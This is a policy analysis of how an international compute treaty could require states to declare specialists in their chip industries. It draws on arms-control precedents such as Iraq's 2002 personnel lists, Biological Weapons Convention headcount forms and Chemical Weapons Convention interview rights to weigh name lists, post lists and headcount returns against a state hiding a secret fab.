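# Which semiconductor roles a compute treaty's key-personnel declarations should cover

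## What a key-personnel declaration is and who works in a chip factory

A key-personnel declaration is a report in which a state tells the other parties to a treaty which specialists work in its chip industry, or at least how many there are and where they work. It would be part of a compute treaty, an international agreement that limits or monitors the chips used to train and run advanced AI. No such treaty exists yet. The state would send the declaration to a verifier, the international body or rival state that checks whether the parties comply. The declaration would cover declarable roles, which are jobs that the treaty defines by their duties and whose holders a state must report. The practice of making declarations comes from arms control, where states have for decades reported missiles, chemical plants and stocks of uranium.

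Computing power is easier to regulate by treaty than most parts of AI, because training a leading system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025).

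Limits like these depend on an accurate count of the world's AI chips, and a secret fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) would make that count wrong. Its chips would appear in no register, and inspectors at the declared data centres would find everything in order. The verifier might not find the hidden chips even once they were in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which makes undeclared clusters harder to find by inspection. Chain of custody, a documented trail for each chip from factory to data centre, could still work if training were spread out this way, but the trail has to start at a fab the verifier knows about.

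The secret fab could be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, so 1,600 would need about a week. AI processors are physically big, and some wafers hold only a few dozen chips, according to Li (2023) in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch company that builds lithography machines. About fifty wafers would therefore be enough if every chip on them worked. In practice, many of the fab's chips would not work, and the rest would probably be slower than H100s. A state that wanted to match the leading AI companies would also need far more than 1,600 chips.

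### What a declaration does

Johnson-Winegar, writing about biological weapons, defines declarations as mandatory periodic reports that describe a state's relevant facilities and research. The most familiar case is nuclear safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors then check those reports at the declared sites and look for undeclared sites.

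A key-personnel declaration is useful even to a verifier who doesn't trust it, because later evidence can contradict it. Suppose an intelligence service learns that a lithography engineer has gone to work at an unmarked industrial park. If the state has declared that all its lithography engineers work at three named fabs, this shows that the declaration is false. Without a declaration, it would show only that one engineer had changed jobs. Fetter (2003) makes the equivalent point about nuclear warheads in *Stockpile declarations*. If every declared warhead carries a tag, finding one without a valid tag proves a violation. He also expects the prospect of later exposure to deter states from filing false declarations, unless they have compelling reasons to cheat.

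Fetter distinguishes a declaration's accuracy (what it lists is true) from its completeness (it leaves nothing out). Completeness is much harder to establish, since a careful plan to hide warheads would give inspectors few clues about where to look. His preferred remedy is for states to hand over past production records, which inspectors then check for consistency with each other and with the current stockpile, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did when South Africa gave up its weapons. Personnel records could be used in a similar way. A hidden fab would need experienced staff, most of whom would have learned the work in a known fab, and past declarations would show who had left the known fabs and when.

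Key-personnel declarations won't work if the treaty is vague about whom they cover. Fetter observes that existing treaties never defined "nuclear warhead" with much precision, and that a treaty could treat an object as a warhead whenever its owner declares it to be one. That rule is simple, but it leaves no way to settle a dispute. A treaty that said "process engineer" and let each state decide who counts would have the same problem. Job titles offer little help. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports 85 separate occupation codes across 3,441 American job advertisements for chip manufacturing, from only 31 employers. This report therefore defines a declarable role by its duties.

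### Three forms of declaration

A state could declare its specialists in a name list, a post list or a headcount return. A post list identifies jobs, and the state names the holder of a job only when the verifier asks. A headcount return gives the number of specialists by role and site. The entries below are invented.

| Form | Example entry | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Name list | Maria Lindqvist, lithography process engineer, Fab 2, since March 2024 | Someone doing that work at Fab 2 whose name is missing from the list |
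| Post list | Fab 2, lithography process engineer, post 14 of 38, filled | The state cannot produce a holder for post 14, or a 39th person does the same job |
| Headcount return | Fab 2: 38 lithography process engineers | Inspectors count 45 |

Fetter describes a similar scale for warheads, with four levels of detail: national totals, totals by type and status, totals by facility, and an itemised list with a serial number for each warhead. He expects states to start with national totals and give more detail as confidence grows. A declaration of headcounts by role and site matches his third level, and a list of names matches his fourth.

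Inspectors can check an itemised declaration by random sampling. If a fraction F of the items at a large site are undeclared, a random sample of n items will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − F)^n. With one item in ten undeclared, a sample of 30 catches at least one 96% of the time. The same calculation applies to engineers as to warheads, so inspectors inside a fab could stop 30 people in declarable roles and compare them with the name list. A headcount return does not allow this, because it does not show whether a particular person is one of the 38. The method works only where inspectors can enter.

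The post list has no exact counterpart on Fetter's ladder, though it resembles his suggestion that states exchange a complete but encrypted list and release the keys to chosen entries later. Encryption makes the state fix every entry on the day it files, whereas a state that files an ordinary post list could wait for the request and then pick a convenient name. A post list would be stronger if the state also deposited the names in sealed or encrypted form at the start.

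### How a chip is made, and who makes it

Karsten and Koslosky divide a fab's technical workforce into two groups. Scientists and engineers have four-year or higher degrees and make up 39% of the American fabrication workforce. They design and improve the manufacturing steps and diagnose problems. Technicians and operators mostly have less formal education. Technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines, and operators run the production line. The staff that tool makers send into customers' fabs also matter to a treaty, as do the managers who decide what the fab produces and who works on it.

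Work on a chip begins with design, usually far from any fab. Designers draw up the circuits, turn them into a physical layout and test the result in simulation before sending it for manufacture, according to *How are microchips made?* by imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD only design chips and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. Almost everyone involved in design is an engineer or a software specialist, and a country can have thousands of them without having a fab.

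The layout then becomes a set of masks. A mask, also called a reticle, carries the pattern, and a lithography machine projects light through it. ASML's *Lithography principles* compares the machine to a projector that shrinks the pattern and prints it repeatedly across the wafer. At very small sizes the printed image is distorted, so engineers deform the mask's pattern to compensate, using models and data from test wafers. Li calls this computational lithography. Engineers do this work at a desk, while technicians operate the equipment that writes and inspects the masks.

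Inside the fab, the wafer goes through a cycle of steps:

1. Deposition: a machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer, for instance by letting gases react on its surface.
2. Lithography: another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography tool exposes it through the mask. The most advanced tools use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre).
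3. Etch: gases or liquid chemicals remove the material that the resist no longer protects. At some layers the fab also implants ions, charged atoms that change how well the silicon conducts.
4. Cleaning: the fab strips off leftover resist and contaminants.
5. Measurement: instruments check the size of the features and whether the new layer lines up with the ones below.

The fab repeats the cycle to build the transistors, which are the chip's switches, and then the metal wiring that connects them. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, each aligned to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The total number of steps depends on how a step is defined. *Microelectronic Processing and Fabrication*, a teaching page from APlusPhysics, puts it at more than 400, and Li's account puts it in the thousands.

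Each kind of step has its own process engineers. For example, a lithography engineer adjusts exposure and focus, while an etch engineer works on gases, pressure and timing. Robots carry the wafers between machines, so operators spend more time watching the line than handling anything. Technicians keep the machines within their limits. Field-service engineers, whom ASML calls customer support engineers, install and repair the tool maker's machines in the customer's fab. They usually work for the tool maker, so they may spend their working days in the fab without being on its payroll. McKinsey also lists facilities staff, quality staff and industrial engineers among the roles a new fab has to fill quickly.

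Process integration engineers and yield engineers work across the whole manufacturing sequence. Integration engineers make the hundreds of separate steps function as one process, since a change in one film can ruin an etch twenty steps later. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and yield engineers trace failures back to their causes. Fabs employ people for this because small losses compound over many steps. If each of 400 steps left 99.9% of the chips unharmed, and failures were independent, about 67% of the chips would survive. At 99% per step, fewer than 2% would. Real failures are not independent, which makes tracing them harder than the arithmetic suggests. This does not settle whether a treaty should list integration and yield engineers ahead of specialists in single steps.

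The terms "process node" and "fab" cause problems in legal texts. A process node is an industry label, such as 28 nm or 5 nm, for a generation of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Some companies also use their own names, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, calls its roughly 7 nm process N+2. A fab is a chip factory, but its boundaries can be unclear. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge, along which an automated track moves wafers. The buildings effectively operate as one fab, but US export controls treat them as two, and only one is on the US government's restricted list. A personnel declaration that followed the legal boundary could omit engineers in the other building.

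After the last layer, engineers and technicians test the wafer, a diamond saw cuts it into chips, and packaging staff mount each good chip on a base that connects it to the rest of the computer. Packaging has its own engineers, technicians and operators, who often work for a different company from the fab. Karsten and Koslosky deliberately leave these workers out, so the 39% figure covers wafer fabrication only.

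At this stage, AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and packaged close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The memory chips come from separate fabs with their own process, integration and yield engineers, and stacking them requires packaging specialists. According to Scher and colleagues, two or three companies dominate the business. A state with a secret processor fab would still have to make this memory, divert it from a declared plant or design a chip that does without it. A declaration that covered only processor fabs would leave out the memory engineers.

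### Why declare people as well as machines

Machines are more obvious things to declare than people because they are large, expensive and few. But a fab also depends on skills that its staff learn on the job and find hard to write down, such as knowing which small drift in a measurement will matter three weeks later. Karsten and Koslosky cite a 2023 survey by the US Bureau of Industry and Security in which companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of training beyond their degrees. Technicians can start much sooner. A course in Arizona, run with Intel and TSMC, covers cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools in ten days, though it does not produce experienced technicians.

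Their job advertisements also support this: electronics-manufacturing skills appear in them 562 times as often as in American advertisements generally. But the researchers selected the advertisements partly by searching for manufacturing terms, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The training survey is better evidence, although it records employers' own estimates and describes newcomers who join a working fab with experienced colleagues. Training would presumably take longer in a secret fab staffed entirely by newcomers. To avoid that delay, the state would have to transfer experienced engineers out of its known fabs. Their names would then either drop off the next name list or stay on it falsely.

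## What AI verification proposals say about chip workers

A treaty could expose a transfer of engineers to a secret fab only if someone were required to keep track of them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a full treaty text with commentary. It has one article on chip factories and two on research, which together cover chip engineers only partly.

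### Factories, research and the people in between

Article VI covers factories and does not mention workers. The agreement's technical body, in effect its inspectorate, would coordinate the monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips, from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly. The aim is to give each new chip a chain of custody and to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. Any plant that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article also covers "key inputs" to chip production, and the commentary gives lithography machines as an example.

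Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Two of its four categories concern hardware: "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited. States could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

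Article IX deals with people. States would identify the areas of work adjacent to restricted research and build relationships with the researchers in them. The verification methods include interviews and monitoring of researchers' employment status. An earlier version also covered their whereabouts, but a later revision leaves this out. The omission matters for chip workers because an engineer could be on a known fab's payroll while working at another site, and monitoring her employment status would not reveal this. It would show only that an engineer had left a fab and, if the record is honest, who employs her now.

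Taken together, Articles VIII and IX already cover some chip engineers. Developing the next process node is restricted research because it advances fabrication, and the people who run the current node are presumably working in an adjacent area. But in their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues write that monitoring "could be extended" to researchers and engineers in chip design and manufacture if states accept the extra cost, which implies that the article does not cover them by default. If a drafter copied both the articles and the notes, one state could cite the articles to argue that these engineers are covered, and another could cite the notes to argue that they are not.

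It is also unclear whether Article IX would apply to engineers at a secret fab that copies a process already running in a declared one, with the same tools and recipes. The fab would violate Article VI because nobody monitors it, but its engineers might not be advancing anything. Similarly, a yield engineer who raises the share of working chips from 60% to 70% gives her country a sixth more AI chips from the same wafers without changing the process node. Article VIII leaves the technical body to decide whether that counts as an advancement in fabrication.

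The draft requires each state to register its larger chip clusters but has no equivalent requirement for the workforce that makes the chips. Each state must file its register within 120 days, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

### Monitoring companies or monitoring people

Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring semiconductor manufacturers instead of their engineers, because it would be cheaper and because fabs are difficult to build. Both reasons are weaker than they first appear.

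The cost argument depends on how many people a state would have to track. The paper puts the workforce of the relevant hardware companies at around a million (the companies it counts employ 896,000), compared with about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Tracking a million people would be expensive, but the paper also says that the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand, about the size of the group of AI researchers it considers feasible to track. Cost is therefore a much weaker reason not to declare a few well-chosen roles than it is not to declare the whole industry.

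Their other reason is that the industry's complex dependencies would make it hard for small groups of rogue individuals to build a fab. This seems right. Fifty engineers with plenty of money would probably fail long before they processed a wafer. They would still need lithography tools, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Under Article VI, any transfer of chip-making equipment would also need the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.

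A government has options that a small group of rogue individuals lacks. It could have a known company buy the tools and then move some of them, or order a foundry to lend staff. It could also turn to domestic tool makers, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Dependence on suppliers restrains a state as long as those suppliers are foreign and report honestly. If the foundry and the tool maker both answer to the government that runs the secret fab, their reports are much less reliable.

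According to the draft's commentary, a determined intelligence community would most likely notice large covert projects in general. A fab with hundreds of staff would be such a project. But intelligence services need somewhere to start, such as the departures from known fabs that past declarations would record. The best reply to the problem of a state-run fab is therefore also a reason to keep some record of people.

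*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms by one of the same researchers, shows the same preference for companies. Two of the mechanisms concern the chip industry. The firms that sell chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) would help ensure customers use it only for permitted work, and foundries such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung would help inspectors check that new chips did not come from restricted research. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to assess their performance. Both mechanisms test whether chips are improving, so neither would detect an undeclared fab making existing designs.

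*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers which inputs to AI a treaty could govern and concludes that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible and raises serious strategic problems. That conclusion concerns the people behind AI development as a whole, a much more scattered group than the staff of a few dozen fabs. A declaration is also less demanding than monitoring, since nobody has to follow the people it lists. Still, the conclusion counts against any scheme in which the verifier tries to track thousands of engineers individually.

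A treaty could cover both companies and people by requiring companies to report on their employees. Employers already know who works for them and in what job, so they could submit a list of names, a list of posts or a headcount at fairly low cost. The alternative is a national register that tracks each specialist from job to job. The table compares what each option would reveal if a state staffed a secret fab in different ways.

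| How the state staffs the secret fab | Reports filed by employers | Register that follows each person |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers resign from a declared fab | The departures appear, but not the destination | A gap or a false new employer appears |
| A declared fab lends engineers and keeps them on its payroll | Nothing appears | Nothing appears |
| Citizens who learned the work abroad come home | A foreign fab reports departures | The returners appear if the foreign state shares its register |
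| Newly trained engineers go straight to the secret fab | Nothing appears | Nothing appears, unless the register includes graduates |

The register works better when engineers resign, but it costs more and intrudes further into people's lives. Neither arrangement reveals when staff are loaned out, which is the easiest method for a government that controls the foundry. Detecting such loans would require checking who is actually in the building, for example through the random sampling that Fetter's method allows, though inspectors might also notice that a declared fab was short of people.

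One mechanism in Scher's catalogue could make false reports riskier. High-risk organisations would periodically submit statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no restricted research is active or planned. A fab's equivalent would state that no process staff are working at an undeclared site. He considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and a government running a secret fab would be one. Their main value would be that at least five people would know they had signed a false statement, and any of them might later talk.

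### Reaching the staff of a fab nobody has declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification. Three consist of hardware on or near the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. The personnel layers need no new technology. The paper focuses on large-scale computing (thousands of chips running for months) rather than on finding fabs, but one of its goals is to confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, and a secret fab could supply the chips for one.

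The paper describes the six layers as largely independent, so that each could in principle verify compliance by itself. I doubt that whistleblowers and interviews are independent of each other in a secret fab. By the paper's own assessment, whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviewing depends on how well they can lie undetected. A state that chose its staff for loyalty would weaken both.

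A larger crew, however, makes it more likely that someone will report a secret fab. If each insider has an independent half-percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 14% for a crew of 30 and 78% for a crew of 300. The half-percent figure is invented, and assuming independence is generous to the verifier, because fear and careful selection affect everyone in the building. But the calculation shows why a state would want to keep its crew small, and why a fab, which needs many workers, is harder to keep secret than a research team.

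The whistleblower provisions in Article X of the draft agreement cover chip workers much better than Article IX does. They protect employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else with material information, which includes technicians and tool makers' field-service engineers as well as the head of lithography. States would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. Non-disclosure agreements would not bind whistleblowers, and states would offer asylum to them and their families.

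Article X also lists falsifying declarations among the violations that people can report, which gives a personnel declaration a further use. Someone at a declared fab who knows that a colleague on the name list left a year ago can report a specific violation without having seen the secret site. If the declaration gave only headcounts, she would need to know the total for her role, which is harder.

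Whether to pay whistleblowers is disputed. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects in sanctions and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues left payment out of the treaty text because states might see it as paying citizens to betray their own countries. A government would probably object even more if the informants were its most valuable engineers.

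To guard against misconduct, Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview. That is reasonable if the suspect is a company or a rogue academic, but it seriously weakens interviews when the suspect is the state, because an engineer would have to accuse her government in front of its official. Interviewing factory staff does have a precedent, since the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview personnel at the facilities they visit. Scher lists polygraphs as an additional screen, though he notes that scientists have not established their reliability.

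An appendix to the draft agreement rates the methods for locating hidden chip clusters. It rates interviews as very useful to a state searching its own territory for all but the smallest clusters, but only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers. The ratings for whistleblowers are reversed. These are the researchers' judgements about data centres, but the reasoning also applies to fabs. A government can compel its own residents to answer questions, whereas a foreign verifier mostly learns what someone chooses to reveal. The appendix also lists some occupations worth interviewing, including data-centre operators and the technicians who install heating and cooling, but it has no similar list for fabs.

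If a tip or an intelligence report pointed to a building, the verifier would want to inspect it. Under Article X, the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. With a name list, they could also look up everyone who came out. If a dozen of those people were listed as staff of a fab 500 kilometres away, the state would have to explain why they were there.

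The Executive Council decides by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Both are among the states most able to build a secret fab. Scher points to a stronger model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no member may refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever demanded one. The draft agreement leaves the two powers free to run their own verification efforts. A personnel declaration would help them even if every inspection request failed, because they could check it against their own intelligence.

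### Who would have to come forward

Scher's catalogue contains the provision closest to a personnel declaration in these proposals. Organisations and individuals that pose a significant risk of doing restricted research would declare themselves to the verifier and accept monitoring. He defines high-risk researchers as those relatively likely to carry out impactful restricted research, for instance because their legitimate work resembles it or they have the relevant expertise and resources. His examples of high-risk organisations are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

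A lithography engineer might meet this definition, but only if the treaty restricts fabrication research. Scher does not specify what a treaty should restrict, and mentions chip design only as a possibility. He estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Only the broadest version of the count includes chip company employees, and it reaches tens of millions because it also includes all software engineers.

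The definition would be hard to apply to chip workers because it depends on how likely someone is to do something. Each state would decide for itself whether a retired etch engineer, or a process engineer at a fab that makes chips for cars, has relevant expertise, just as it would decide who counts as a "process engineer" if the term were undefined. A definition based on duties would be easier to check, because an inspector can see whether someone adjusts the exposure settings on a lithography tool, but it would miss people who have the skill and currently do something else.

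Chip workers may also become more important to a treaty relative to AI researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A covert project now needs both human experts and computing power, but it would need only computing power once AI systems can do the research. A list of AI researchers would then reveal little about what a state was doing, and control over the supply of chips would matter more. This is a reason to start with chip workers, but automation might eventually reduce the staff a fab needs too, so a list of them might not stay useful.

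### People as a limited resource

Harack and colleagues describe the same problem for AI that Fetter found with warheads, which is that accuracy is easier to verify than completeness. A state can show fairly convincingly what one team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. Verifiers therefore tend to base their work on declarations, which in the report cover people as well as objects, sites and processes.

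Scarce inputs can also help verifiers. If an input is finite and the verifier can account for most of it, the remainder limits the size of a hidden programme. Harack and colleagues apply this mainly to computing power and acknowledge that secret chip production would make the accounting inaccurate. But they argue that the more money and skilled labour a country puts into known chip production, the less it has for secret production. The verifier could use this to roughly estimate how much production might be hidden.

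Checking a declaration against an outside estimate of the workforce works only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the number of workers a secret fab needs. Suppose a state declares 400 lithography process engineers, and outside analysts put the country's total at 450, give or take 10%. The true total is then between 405 and 495, so the declaration omits between 5 and 95 engineers. If a small secret fab needed 30 of them, the verifier could neither detect it nor rule it out.

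That condition is easiest to meet in countries with small chip industries. A 10% error on a national total of 40 engineers is four people, so a missing crew of 30 would be obvious. On a total of 4,000, the error is 400, enough for several crews. This accounting would therefore work worst for the largest chip-making states, which also have the largest number of experienced people to spare. The supply of skilled labour is also less fixed than that of uranium. A state can train more engineers or hire them from abroad, and one engineer can split her week between two fabs. I think the accounting is worth doing as a supplement, especially for smaller states, but no treaty should depend on it.

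### Where a definition of chip roles would go

Neither the draft agreement nor Scher's catalogue defines any job in a chip factory. The draft refers to "researchers and engineers involved in semiconductor design and manufacture", which could mean anyone from a circuit designer at Nvidia to a process engineer at SMIC. The catalogue's chip-industry mechanisms name companies but no occupations. The summary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides its personnel layers by method and treats the AI workforce as one large group. This is partly because these works mostly address other problems, such as how to check what declared chips are doing. Scher and colleagues do recognise that know-how matters. They include controls to keep tacit knowledge, as well as chips and hardware, away from groups of concern among the steps that states could take today.

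The structure of the draft agreement may also have contributed. Its technical body has one division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards and another for research controls. Fabs fall under the first and people mostly fall under the second, so neither division is clearly responsible for the people who work in fabs.

The draft leaves room to define declarable roles in the annex required by Article VI, which must specify which plants count as AI chip production facilities and how the technical body will monitor them. The definition would fit better there than in Article IX because it would tie the roles to production and avoid arguments about whether a yield engineer does research. The technical body could propose changes to the definitions as the industry changed, and these would take effect without a formal amendment unless a member of the Executive Council vetoed them. Scher and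 colleagues also outline a staged approach to the full agreement, starting with limited declarations about hardware, chips and AI research. Declaring only headcounts would suit that stage, since it reveals the least.

A name list would be harder to accept under this draft. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, including declarations, unfiltered to the American and Chinese verification teams. Those teams would build on each country's intelligence services, so each service would learn from a name list which of the other country's engineers to recruit.

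## How earlier treaties and chip laws defined the people they covered

Drafters can find wording for that missing definition in older texts. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to a list of the people in Iraq's weapons programmes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention report how many people work in their biological defence laboratories, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can question the staff of the plants they visit. American export law restricts what certain people may do for advanced chip factories in China. None of these texts was written for a compute treaty, and each would cover different people in the same fab.

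### Iraq's list of names

Resolution 1441, which the UN Security Council adopted on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to show that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) inspected the others. The resolution gave both bodies the right to receive "the names of all personnel currently and formerly associated with" the programmes and their research, development and production facilities (United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002).

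This wording is very broad. "All personnel" sets no minimum level of skill or seniority, and "formerly" has no time limit, so it includes people who left decades earlier. "Associated with" doesn't specify how close the connection must be. It clearly covers a chemist who worked on a nerve agent for the chemical programme, and it may also cover the driver who delivered her solvents.

The names were also separate from Iraq's main declaration. Iraq had 30 days to declare its weapons, materials, facilities and the work done in them, but the paragraph listing these contents does not mention staff, so inspectors had to ask for the names. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, requested them in a letter of 12 December, according to UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002). Iraq replied before the end of the month with more than 500 names.

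Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council in January that Iraq had named some 400 people from its biological, chemical and missile programmes. The higher figure probably differs because it includes nuclear staff. UNSCOM, the commission that inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, had interviewed or found in documents more than 3,500 people associated with the same programmes. Iraq's list was therefore about 11% as long as UNSCOM's, rising to about 14% when Iraq added some 80 names after talks in Baghdad.

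Iraq may have listed only scientists and managers, while UNSCOM counted anyone whose connection to a programme had come up in an interview or a document, so the gap doesn't prove that Iraq was hiding people. Because the resolution left "associated" undefined, neither side could show that the other had counted wrongly. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, so the short list was a poor guide to whether weapons existed. If a compute treaty used similar wording, a state that read the definition narrowly would file much the same list as a state that was hiding the crew of a secret fab.

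UNMOVIC had stronger evidence than the totals. According to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the list was inadequate because it left out people whom Iraq had named in an earlier declaration. The definition could hardly explain that omission. Under a compute treaty, this kind of check would work only from the second declaration onward, since there would be no earlier declaration to compare with the first. One solution is to require chip companies to submit several years of old personnel records with the first declaration, much as Fetter proposed for warhead production records.

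Iraq continued to add names. In February it sent lists of people who had taken part in destroying weapons in the summer of 1991. The IAEA reported that in March Iraq submitted 183 more names from the chemical programme alone, almost half as many as the first list had for three programmes combined. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 31 lists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed prohibited materials.

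The February lists were based on a much narrower question than the one in the resolution. Whether someone helped to destroy missiles in the summer of 1991 has a definite answer because the question specifies an activity and a date. According to UNMOVIC's record of his speech, Blix told the Council on 7 March that the people on these lists might be relevant sources of information. A treaty could also identify chip workers by activity and date, for example by requiring the names of everyone who adjusted exposure settings on a lithography tool at Fab 2 in 2027.

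Blix wanted the names for two reasons. People who had worked in the programmes could act as witnesses where documents were missing, and it would be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs. The second reason is closer to the purpose of a compute treaty, but a name alone does little to show what work someone now does. The resolution entitled inspectors to names, but not to each person's duties, qualifications or current employer. UNMOVIC (2003) later listed the "qualification and background of key personnel" among the subjects it was still charting. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA also wanted to understand which people Iraq could employ to restart a weapons programme. A treaty should therefore require each entry to give the person's duties, place of work and dates as well as the name.

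Under Resolution 1441, false statements and omissions in Iraq's declarations, combined with any failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach" of its obligations, and the Council had warned of serious consequences. But omissions are difficult to punish when the definition doesn't make clear which names are required, and when thousands of names were missing from Iraq's list, UNMOVIC called it inadequate and kept asking.

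### Staff numbers under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members instead exchange annual reports known as confidence-building measures. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) include a headcount return for every facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to a national biological defence programme. For each one, the state gives:

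- the total number of personnel
- the number who are military and the number who are civilian
- the numbers of scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff
- a list of the scientific disciplines of the scientists and engineers
- an approximate number of contractor staff, if there are any.

This form would reveal little about a fab. A fab might report 600 engineers and 800 technicians, and list the engineers' disciplines as lithography, etch, deposition and measurement. The verifier would not know whether the fab had 20 lithography engineers or 200, because the form includes a headcount for each category of staff but not for each discipline. A headcount return for a compute treaty would need a separate number for each declarable role.

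The form also leaves "scientist", "engineer" and "technician" undefined. A company could separate engineers from technicians by degree, pay grade or duties, so a state could change its figures just by relabelling jobs.

The rules for counting contractors are also unclear. The instructions include people "contracted full time for more than six months" in the total staff. The form also has a separate entry for the approximate number of contractors, but doesn't specify whether that number includes contractors already counted in the total. Two honest states could therefore report identical buildings differently. A tool maker's engineer who spends four months installing machines would be missing from the total and might appear only in the approximate number. A treaty could avoid this by counting everyone who performs a declarable role at the site, whoever pays them.

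If a building also houses other work, the state reports only the part that belongs to biological defence. This is sensible for a university laboratory with one defence project, but in a fab that runs old and new processes side by side, it would let the state decide how to divide engineers who work on both. Counting everyone in the building who holds a declarable role would be safer.

Even accurate headcounts can hide a transfer. If a state moved 30 of a fab's 38 lithography engineers to a secret site and hired 30 graduates to replace them, it would still report 38 on its next return. The treaty could reveal this with little extra work by requiring states to report how many people joined and left during the year. A return showing that 30 had joined and 30 had left would give the verifier good reason to ask where the 30 had gone. The biological forms do not require these numbers, and they allow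 a state to tick a box marked "nothing new to declare" and give the year of its last declaration. Under a compute treaty, that box would let a state leave a complete change of staff undeclared because the total had stayed the same.

The reports are also slow to show changes. Each covers a calendar year and is due by 15 April the following year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*. If an engineer left on 2 January 2024, the state would not have to report the change until 15 April 2025, more than 15 months later.

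The biological forms also require states to draw a diagram of each programme's organisation and reporting lines, including the participating facilities, which reveals more than the headcounts do. For a fab, such a diagram would show the team responsible for each group of steps and the managers above it. If it went down to individual jobs, it would amount to a post list.

### Starting from the facility

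The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors the right to interview "any facility personnel". This covers the people who work at the inspected site without listing names or job titles, which is simpler because the treaty doesn't have to define "chemical engineer".

"Facility personnel" is still somewhat vague about visitors. A technician from an equipment supplier might be at the plant every day, and the host state could argue that she is on the supplier's staff, not the facility's. This would matter more in a fab, where tool makers' engineers may work for years. A treaty could refer to "any person working at the facility" instead.

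The larger limitation is that the right helps only at facilities inspectors already know about. At those facilities, it would make a personnel declaration easier to check, because inspectors could ask people what they do and compare their answers with the list.

Interview conditions under the Chemical Weapons Convention also differ from those in Iraq. Representatives of the inspected state are present and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to hold private interviews inside or outside Iraq and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Even with these powers and the names of the people it wanted to interview, UNMOVIC obtained only 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested between January and March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association.

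The people named in the annex's list are inspectors. The convention's secretariat sends every member state the inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. Each state then has 30 days to reject anyone on the list. Inspectors choose this work, so their consent does not show that a state's most valuable engineers would accept similar treatment. The format is still useful because a verifier can learn much more from a person's qualifications and experience than from a job title.

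### An American rule that lists activities

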